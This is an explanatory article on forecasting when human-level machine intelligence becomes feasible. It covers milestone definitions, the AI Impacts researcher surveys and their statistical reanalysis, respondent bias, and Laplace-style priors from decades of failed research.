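# Estimating When Human-Level Machine Intelligence Becomes Feasible

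## What it means to forecast when machine intelligence becomes feasible

A feasibility forecast in artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of when it will become technically possible to build machines that match people across most of the work people do. Researchers have made such estimates, usually called "AI timelines", since the 1960s, and companies, investors and governments now plan around them. Published dates range from 2027 into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how quickly AI is improving and how far present methods can go, and partly because they use the same name for different events. A date is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies the event.

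### Possible, built, in use

A technology has at least three dates: when somebody could build it, when somebody does, and when most of its potential users have adopted it. Feasibility is the earliest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year. They told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. Someone may build the system within months of that date, or much later if it costs too much to interest anyone or a government forbids it.

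*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the sequence differently, into the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the start of measurable change in society. This scheme begins with a system that already exists, so it omits any that a laboratory could build but hasn't. It does explain why people often argue over forecasts that don't conflict. For example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

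The automation of telephone operators' work shows how far apart the dates can lie. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, automated this work. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and a handful of independent companies adopted it. AT&T ran pilot tests in the early 1900s and found the machines no cheaper or better than operators. It tested them almost continuously from 1907, but they did not match operators on connection times and error rates until about 1917. AT&T then recommended them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators, and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Mechanical switching reached 32 percent of the company's system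 by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Dial service replaced the last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

When automatic telephone switching became feasible depends on the standard. A machine that could connect a call existed in 1889, but one that could do it as well as an operator was not feasible in 1907, in Grace and colleagues' sense, because a rich and well-informed company was trying and failing to make one. It was feasible by about 1917. Construction took roughly two more years, and full adoption took nearly sixty.

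AT&T had the capital and made its own equipment, so a lack of either does not explain the delay. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers, so replacing them required new handsets, new directories, different accounting and prices that regulators had to approve. The benefit of automation also depended on the size of the exchange. The number of possible connections among n subscribers is n(n − 1)/2, which passes a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. A village exchange had far fewer possible connections than a city exchange, so automating it saved very little.

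AI software can spread much faster than automatic telephone switching did because it needs no new exchange buildings. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. But AT&T was delayed largely by having to rearrange everything around the switchboard, and distributing software quickly doesn't remove the need for that kind of change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's observed use covered 33 percent. The comparison is rough because the theoretical figure is based on early-2023 capabilities and the usage figure comes from one company's product. The theoretical figure also concerns doubling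 a worker's speed, which is much easier than replacing the worker.

### The milestones

"Human-level" is no more a single threshold than "automatic switching" was. These are the milestones that recur in the forecasts.

| Milestone | What it takes |
| --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), strict | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| HLMI, loose | A machine carries out most professions at least as well as a typical person |
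| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most cognitive work; each forecaster sets the exact bar |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI's effect on the economy is comparable to that of the industrial revolution |
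| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would keep the AI in preference to all its human software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |

The loose version of HLMI comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. It leaves open four quantities that Luke Muehlhauser specified in a 2016 study for the funder Open Philanthropy. His machine must handle 95 percent of the occupations that American labour statisticians list, perform as well as the median paid worker, need at most six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times what the worker costs. Each threshold could be set differently. Someone worried about jobs might settle for 70 percent of occupations but insist on human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations,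 such as AI research and computer security, demand 90th-percentile skill and ignore cost. The cost threshold alone can shift a date by a decade. If the price of running a system halved every year, it would take just over thirteen years to fall from 10,000 times a worker's cost to equal it.

Strict HLMI, the AI Impacts version that Grace and colleagues used, is far harder to achieve than the loose version. Machines must do every task, including manual work, better and more cheaply than human workers. Authors sometimes mix up the two versions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, give the strict meaning in their summary and the loose one in their list of definitions.

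FAOL should arrive no later than strict HLMI, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet researchers date it about seventy years later. Both survey definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which contradicts Sarma and colleagues' description of FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues allow that some respondents may have read adoption into the question anyway, which would account for the gap. In that case, the late date is no reason to think FAOL itself is harder.

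TED-AI is a higher standard than loose HLMI because it compares machines with the best experts instead of typical workers. It is easier to meet than strict HLMI, which covers the same cognitive work and also physical work. AGI is usually defined similarly to loose HLMI, though "most" has no agreed value.

TAI doesn't fit on this ladder because it is defined by its effect, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A system that automated scientific research might cause that acceleration before any machine qualified as HLMI, while an AGI that was never used outside the laboratory might not cause it.

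The two milestones for AI research, AC and SAR, cover a single industry. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say a company has an AC if it would sooner dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. A company can meet this test and still have good reason to keep its engineers, for example if AI alone would produce 10 units of software a month, the engineers alone 8, and both together 30. An SAR is harder to build because research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, and because an SAR is compared with the best researchers in the world. TED-AI covers a broader range of work than SAR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

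People also use "timelines" for dates that have little to do with feasibility. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### A forecast as a spread of probability

Nobody can name the year with confidence, so forecasters spread probability over many years. They usually present this as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone will have become feasible by each year. The median is the year when the curve crosses 50 percent. The 10 percent point, defined the same way, matters most to anyone who has to be ready for an early arrival. The right-hand tail is the probability left over for distant years, or for never. Medians are more convenient than averages partly because a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite average date.

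Grace and colleagues collected three points per person, for instance the years to which a respondent would assign 10, 50 and 90 percent, and fitted a gamma distribution to them. This is a distribution over waiting times whose shape is set by two numbers, so it generally cannot match all three points exactly. Its cumulative probability also approaches 100 percent over time, so it represents an answer of "perhaps never" as "perhaps very late". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and combining them both require judgement.

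Most of these distributions peak in the near future and have a long right tail, so the most likely single year falls before the median. This difference has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI, and seven months later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, attributes the long tail partly to an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and the research workforce. If the milestone hasn't arrived before that slowdown, the remaining probability is spread over many years of slower growth.

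A median alone can leave out most of what a planner needs. Suppose that in late 2026 two hypothetical forecasters, Ines and Omar, both give 2046 as their median for HLMI. Ines sees a 40 percent chance that present methods are enough. If they are, she puts the chance of HLMI at 50 percent by 2031 and 100 percent by 2046. If they aren't, she puts it at zero by 2031, one in six by 2046 and one in three by 2066. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, for 2031 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 50 percent, for 2046. Omar thinks HLMI needs about twenty years of steady work, whatever the method.

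| | 10% point | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2066 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 2029 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Omar | 2036 | 2% | 50% | 95% |

Ines gives the next five years ten times the probability that Omar does. If 2031 passes without HLMI or any other relevant news, Ines removes the 20 percent she had placed on those years and rescales the rest. She had originally given HLMI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2066, and (60 − 20)/80 is 50 percent, so her median jumps to 2066, while Omar's barely moves.

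### Conditional forecasts

Many published dates are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not include this condition for FAOL. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues largely assumed that investment and scaling will continue, although AI has had "winters" in which progress stalled.

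Conditions of this kind take war, economic collapse and perhaps regulation out of the calculation. Anyone who wants an all-things-considered forecast has to put them back:

P(by year T) = P(no disruption) × P(by T, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(by T, given disruption)

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by some year if nothing disrupts progress and a 10 percent chance if something does. If the forecaster puts the chance of disruption at 20 percent, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent, so the median that accounts for disruption is later than the published one. The correction tends to grow for distant dates because there is more time for a disruption to occur.

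The survey's condition also excludes only negative disruptions. Muehlhauser's list of events that could upset a forecast includes social collapse and an unwillingness to proceed, but also events that would hasten AI, such as a neuroscience breakthrough that revealed the brain's algorithms. Respondents still have to allow for events of this second kind. It is also unclear whether a treaty that stopped large AI projects while other sciences continued would count as a disruption of "human scientific activity". Such a pause could delay two of the three dates. It would delay only construction if laboratories could already build the system, but it would also delay feasibility if it prevented experiments that would have improved the methods.

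### Funding, competition and feedback

Three factors besides feasibility can change a forecast. Funding pays for the computing power, staff and data that research uses. Competition leads companies and countries to spend more and to build systems sooner once they know how. Feedback occurs when existing AI systems speed up AI research.

Funding, competition and feedback from AI systems into research all work through feasibility. More money doesn't help if the method cannot work, or once a laboratory has reached the goal. Competition to build something impossible only makes rivals lose money faster, and feedback cannot begin until AI systems can do useful research. In Ines's forecast, present methods suffice in 40 percent of cases, and only in those cases could larger budgets for these methods raise the 20 percent probability she gives to 2031. In the remaining cases, the money would help only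 if some of it paid for work that produced the missing idea.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that the past decade had seen half as much of each of five inputs, including funding. Respondents judged that every input had contributed substantially to progress. But the methods were working during that decade, so the answers are little evidence of how much funding helps when methods aren't working.

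Forecasters have estimated the date of feasibility in seven ways. They have surveyed AI researchers, reasoned from how long the field has gone without success, and compared the computing power required with what money can buy. They have also multiplied the probabilities of a chain of necessary conditions, and convened panels of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The other two methods are extrapolating trends in coding ability and research automation, and measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research.

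## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2026

Researchers have polled one another about human-level AI since at least 1972. That year, Donald Michie, who led early work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show the intelligence of an adult human. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. This measure was coarse because the only options above 20 years were 50 and "more than 50".

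Forty years later, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed people from two series of conferences, members of the Greek AI society, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median respondent gave loose HLMI (machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person) a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

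In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90 percent of human tasks by 2043 and 99 percent by 2068. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine learning researchers in late 2019. The median forecast for machines that match the typical paid worker on more than 90 percent of tasks was 2060.

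### The AI Impacts surveys

Those four surveys can't show whether opinion has changed, because their questions and respondents differed. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has come closer to a consistent series by surveying researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times, with almost the same wording. The first three rounds produced these dates for a 50% chance of strict HLMI (every task) and of FAOL (every occupation).

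| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, two years earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but where they checked, respondents from the original two venues held very similar opinions to the others. The wider sample is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier dates.

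Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Thirty-two tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their dates came forward by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so one year was a modest share of the wait, whereas the wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. The task forecasts alone don't justify that thirteen-year shift. One guess is that researchers who had just seen a general-purpose chatbot found it easier to believe that machines would eventually do everything, without becoming much more optimistic about any particular task.

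AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and released the report in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues, reviewing the field in early 2026, were therefore still treating answers from October 2023 as the latest from a large survey. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 researchers took part in the 2024 round. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in about 2054. The 2023 respondents had put this at about 2050, so another year of progress had not brought the date any closer. (OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.)

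### From three answers to a curve

Nobody who takes these surveys draws a probability curve. Each respondent types three numbers per milestone, and the analysts build the curve afterwards.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of two question formats. The fixed-probability format asks how many years will pass before the milestone becomes 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The fixed-year format asks for the probability that the milestone will have become feasible within set horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the longest horizon is 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts has kept so that the rounds remain comparable.) Both formats yield three pairs of a year and a probability.

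Three points leave the rest of the curve open. To fill it in, Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, whose density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where t is the number of years since the survey, k is the shape, θ is the scale, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger scale stretches the curve over more years. The shape governs how the yearly chance of arrival changes for as long as the milestone hasn't arrived. If k is 1 that chance is constant, and if k is more than 1 it starts at zero and climbs toward a ceiling of 1/θ.

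Suppose that in October 2023 a researcher, Mei, answers the fixed-probability questions about HLMI with 5, 20 and 50 years, the median answers that year. She is giving HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2043 and 90 percent by 2073. Fitting her curve means finding the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared errors in probability at those three points.

A simple first try is k = 1, with θ set to 28.9 years so that the curve passes through her 50 percent point. This curve is too spread out, with too much probability in the first five years and too little in the first fifty. Raising k and lowering θ narrows it, and the errors almost vanish when k is about 1.6 and θ is about 15.5 years.

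| | Mei's answer | k = 1, θ = 28.9 | k = 1.6, θ = 15.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2028 | 10% | 15.9% | 9.4% |
| By 2043 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| By 2073 | 90% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.0094 | 0.00007 |

The fitted curve also gives probabilities for years that Mei never considered, such as 24 percent by 2033. It peaks at (k − 1)θ, a little over nine years after the survey, so the most likely year for HLMI to arrive on her curve is around 2033, even though her median is 2043.

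To combine the responses, Grace and colleagues average the probabilities from everyone's fitted curves for each future year. The average reaches 50 percent in 2047, though no individual need have named that year. In the middle 70 percent of answers to the fixed-probability question, the dates for an even chance of HLMI ranged from about 2030 to about 2073. Researchers seem not to realise how much they disagree. When asked how far their view on HLMI timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 percent of respondents answered "A lot".

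### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Both question formats elicit points on the same curve, so they should give the same date. In 2023 the fixed-probability answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the fixed-year answers implied an even chance within 34 years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the difference must come from the questions rather than the respondents. The discrepancy is easy to see when we compare Mei's curve with the median probabilities that fixed-year respondents gave for the same horizons.

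| Horizon | Mei's fitted curve | Median fixed-year answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and give the two equal weight. It may matter that the fixed-probability format assumes HLMI will become 90 percent likely at some point. A sceptic has to type "never" to reject that assumption, but can simply give low probabilities in the fixed-year format. The fixed-year horizons might also influence answers, if respondents take 10, 20 and 40 years to mean "early", "middling" and "late".

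The 2047 date falls between the 2040 and 2057 dates that the two question formats produced, so a survey that used only one format would have reported a noticeably different date. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 depends less on the format, since even the 2023 fixed-year date of 2057 is earlier than the 2022 combined date of 2060. Changes between rounds are probably more reliable than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should affect each round similarly if the wording stays the same.

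### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is a much bigger problem. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions, and 1,714 answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The FAOL group gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years after the HLMI group's 50 percent date. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Since HLMI in the strict sense should entail FAOL, the two groups' forecasts are incompatible unless the groups understood the questions differently.

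*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, considers the possible explanations and finds none fully satisfactory. The FAOL group may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction not to. If so, they expect employers to keep hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do the work better and more cheaply. That is possible, but it would be a striking prediction, and nobody knows whether the respondents meant to make it.

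Another possible explanation is that the FAOL group allowed for disasters, which only the HLMI question told respondents to exclude. The estimated probability of HLMI reaches 50 percent in 2047, while in Adamczewski's rerun of the analysis the probability of FAOL reaches only 20 percent in 2051. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would need to see about a 60 percent chance of a disruption before mid-century that stops AI from getting there (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The essay's author points out that COVID didn't set AI back by decades, and doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough to notice the missing condition.

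The author's best guess is that the gap comes from what people imagine a "task" to be. They may think of tasks as mental work, or as something narrow and well specified, and of occupations as including physical work and vague responsibilities. The preceding questions would have encouraged this. Respondents asked about HLMI had first estimated dates for four tasks drawn at random from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Those asked about FAOL had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The FAOL group therefore came to the question with hard cases in mind, and respondents gave surgeons and AI researchers later dates than any of the 39 tasks.

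Respondents seem not to have considered every task when they forecast HLMI. Their combined forecast for solving long-standing open problems in mathematics was 27 years, or about 2050, which is three years later than their forecast for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task. Few individuals contradicted themselves, because most people who dated HLMI were not asked the mathematics question. But if they had been considering the hardest tasks they could think of, the HLMI date should have been later.

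The random draw of tasks makes this explanation testable. If people use the examples to fill in the meaning of "every task", those who drew hard tasks should have given later dates for HLMI than those who drew easy ones. The essay suggests this comparison, and AI Impacts already has the data for it.

One reader of the essay suggested that some respondents give later dates for automating every occupation because that would include chief executives and politicians, which amounts to an AI takeover, and they don't want to contemplate one. But "every task" also includes running companies and governments, so this would explain the gap only if people overlooked the implication in the HLMI question and noticed it in the FAOL question.

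Whatever the cause, researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind and form an answer from whatever the question makes them think of. This is a particular problem for FAOL. In the fixed-year format, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10 percent chance within 50 years, the longest horizon offered. The date for a 50 percent chance therefore lies well beyond that horizon and depends on how the analysts extend the curve. The FAOL date also moved from 2138 to 2164 to 2116, while the HLMI date moved much less. The essay suggests that 2116 can be read as "maybe never".

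Many authors report the HLMI date and leave out FAOL. Adamczewski looked through 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey, and seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only HLMI, one gave both and none gave only FAOL. But if respondents took "task" to mean something narrow, the HLMI date refers to a machine less capable than most people mean by AGI, and FAOL might be the nearer match. The two dates are most of a lifetime apart, and the survey can't settle which reading is right.

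### Fitting and averaging the answers again

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the dates depend on the analysts' choices. He began with the gamma curves, which fit Mei's answers well but fit some other respondents' answers badly.

The measure of error makes this worse. Squared error gives a five-point miss the same weight at 50 percent as at 99 percent, although the miss at 99 percent is a far larger change in the odds. One respondent thought a milestone 90 percent likely within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent, or odds of several thousand to one. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, −Σ[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the respondent's probability and q the curve's. It penalises such false certainty heavily. He estimates that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of respondents.

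He then refitted everyone's answers with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, so the bad ones had little effect on the average.

The choice between mean and median matters more. If five respondents give a milestone probabilities of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 83 percent by 2040, the mean is 20 percent, mostly because of one person, and the median is 5 percent. If the same five give 20, 85, 95, 100 and 100 percent by 2100, the mean is 80 percent and the median is 95 percent. In the 2023 answers for both HLMI and FAOL, using the median likewise lowers the probability of arrival by early dates and raises it for distant dates, which makes the combined curve steeper.

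Other rules handle extreme answers poorly. Averaging years instead of probabilities fails because some respondents typed "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and fewer than one "never" per hundred answers would be enough to produce that figure. Many statisticians favour the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to small probabilities. For two forecasts of 0.1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 percent. But under that rule a single answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent determines the result regardless of the other answers, and many respondents gave such answers.

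Adamczewski's other change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and to pool the answers with equal weight. His summary compares the results as follows.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

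(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Pooling the two groups' forecasts is defensible. Grace and colleagues already average over the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats, which also disagree, and readers will remember only one date, so it should not be the one that suits somebody's preconceptions. But if the HLMI group was thinking about narrow tasks and the FAOL group about whole jobs, or about adoption, 2073 is a midpoint between forecasts of two different events. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence in the median. He would rather people quote the 20 and 80 percent points than any single year.

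He is much more confident that charts should show how widely respondents differ. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1 and 60 percent for automation by 2048. The published charts showed only a narrow band around the average. That band measures how precisely a large sample estimates the average, but readers could easily mistake it for agreement among respondents.

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis as an improvement and planned to use its code for later rounds. The reanalysis also made some readers trust the respondents less. In replies to *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one reader noted that at least a quarter of the supposed experts were certain of full automation by 2103, and another attributed this to overconfidence. The complaint seems fair. A fitted curve can rise to 100 percent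 even if the respondent never gave that figure, but many respondents did enter 0 or 100 percent themselves, and nobody has grounds for certainty about the 22nd century.

### Who answered

AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in the six venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15 percent of the recipients took part, so the respondents could be quite unrepresentative. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

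AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, responds to this. The invitation offered $50 and mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few recipients would have known that the survey covered catastrophic risk. Only about 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95 percent of those who answered one reached the end. A response rate of 15 percent is fairly normal for such a large mailing, and a similarly sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4 percent.

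Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84 percent of it. The Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. If 40 percent of the invited authors had studied in Asia, they would have made up about 34 percent of the respondents, and correcting for that would make the average date less than a year earlier.

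People who work on the risks of advanced AI were probably more eager than others to take part, and they may expect HLMI sooner. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so this group probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample. Even if all of them gave HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2047, the other respondents would still give it about 45 percent on average.

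These checks can't rule out a difference between respondents and the 85 percent who didn't reply. If nonrespondents would have given an average 40 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, the figure for the whole field would be 41.5 percent instead of 50. AI Impacts has good evidence that its result on extinction risk doesn't depend on enthusiasts, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. But that evidence concerns only risk estimates, and people who expect HLMI soon may differ from people who worry about it.

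The respondents had also spent a median of only five years in their main area of AI, as expected in a survey of conference authors, many of whom are students. It isn't obvious that older researchers would give better dates, or even different ones. In the 2016 round, neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's date for HLMI.

### Present methods and the pace of research

Other polls have asked researchers about matters that affect when HLMI arrives, without asking for a date. In early November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much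 for the figures to measure a trend. A preference about speed also doesn't imply a timeline, since a researcher might want a slowdown because HLMI looks close or because existing systems already do harm.

The poll most directly relevant to feasibility appears in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel polled 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

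A researcher can agree with both this result and the AI Impacts dates, although the two seem to conflict. Someone who gives present methods a 20 percent chance of being enough might still give HLMI even odds by 2047 if they expect a new idea in the next two decades. Their near-term probability of HLMI would then come almost entirely from the chance that present methods are enough.

The AAAI answers also depend on what respondents counted as a "current approach". Todd lists four sources of recent progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and software that lets models work as agents. Respondents who had only the pretraining of larger language models in mind could reject scaling and still expect a combination of all four to succeed. Answering "very unlikely" while counting all four as current approaches was a much stronger claim, that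 AGI needs something nobody has invented yet.

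## A forecast from how long AI research has gone without success

Researchers who answer surveys draw on what they know about current AI, and they disagree about what it implies. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried leaving that knowledge out. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956 and receives only annual updates on how much research and computing power AI has used, and on whether anyone has built AGI. He then asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given year.

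Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He focused on the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2036, given that it hadn't by the end of 2020. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering the detailed evidence, and Davidson called his "semi-informative" because it uses some history of technology but nothing about what AI systems can do.

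### The rule of succession

The calculation starts from a puzzle of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose someone knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. How confident should they be that it will rise tomorrow? They shouldn't be certain after, say, three sunrises, even though the observed frequency is 100 percent. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the frequency of sunrises after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

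After n years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of AGI in the next year. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from then gives 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, and so a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The probability of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20 percent.

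The rule gives implausibly high odds when we apply it to 1956. With no failures yet, it gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. Even the field's early enthusiasts weren't that hopeful. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. Good was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he thought only more likely than not.

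The early odds also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary, because the first trial gets a 50 percent chance however short it is. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification to deal with this kind of problem. A forecast that began far too high will still be too high after 64 failures.

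### A lower starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but chose the first-trial probability himself. If that probability is 1/N, then after n failures

P(next trial succeeds) = 1/(N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's best guess for N was 300, which gives a probability of 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 percent, for the 16 years to 2036.

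With N at 300, the chance of success reaches 50 percent only after 299 years, so 64 years of failure are no great surprise. They lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The same formula gives 5.1 percent for the first 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, so six decades of failure took less than one percentage point off the forecast. Nearly all the pessimism comes from the initial judgement that AGI is hard. People often say that AGI can't be close because researchers have been failing to build it for so long, but on this model the failures alone are weak evidence. (Firms in a research race face a similar inference when their own projects fail.)

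A fuller version of the formula, 1/(N + n/v), allows for different degrees of confidence in the starting point through v, the number of "virtual successes", like Laplace's imaginary sunrise. Suppose N is 100 and researchers then fail for a century. The annual chance falls from 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson found the last two drops implausible and mostly used 1. When N is 300, the choice of v matters little, since halving it lowers the 2036 forecast only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

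The choice of N matters much more. Davidson looked for a value in four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | First-year probability it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
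| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

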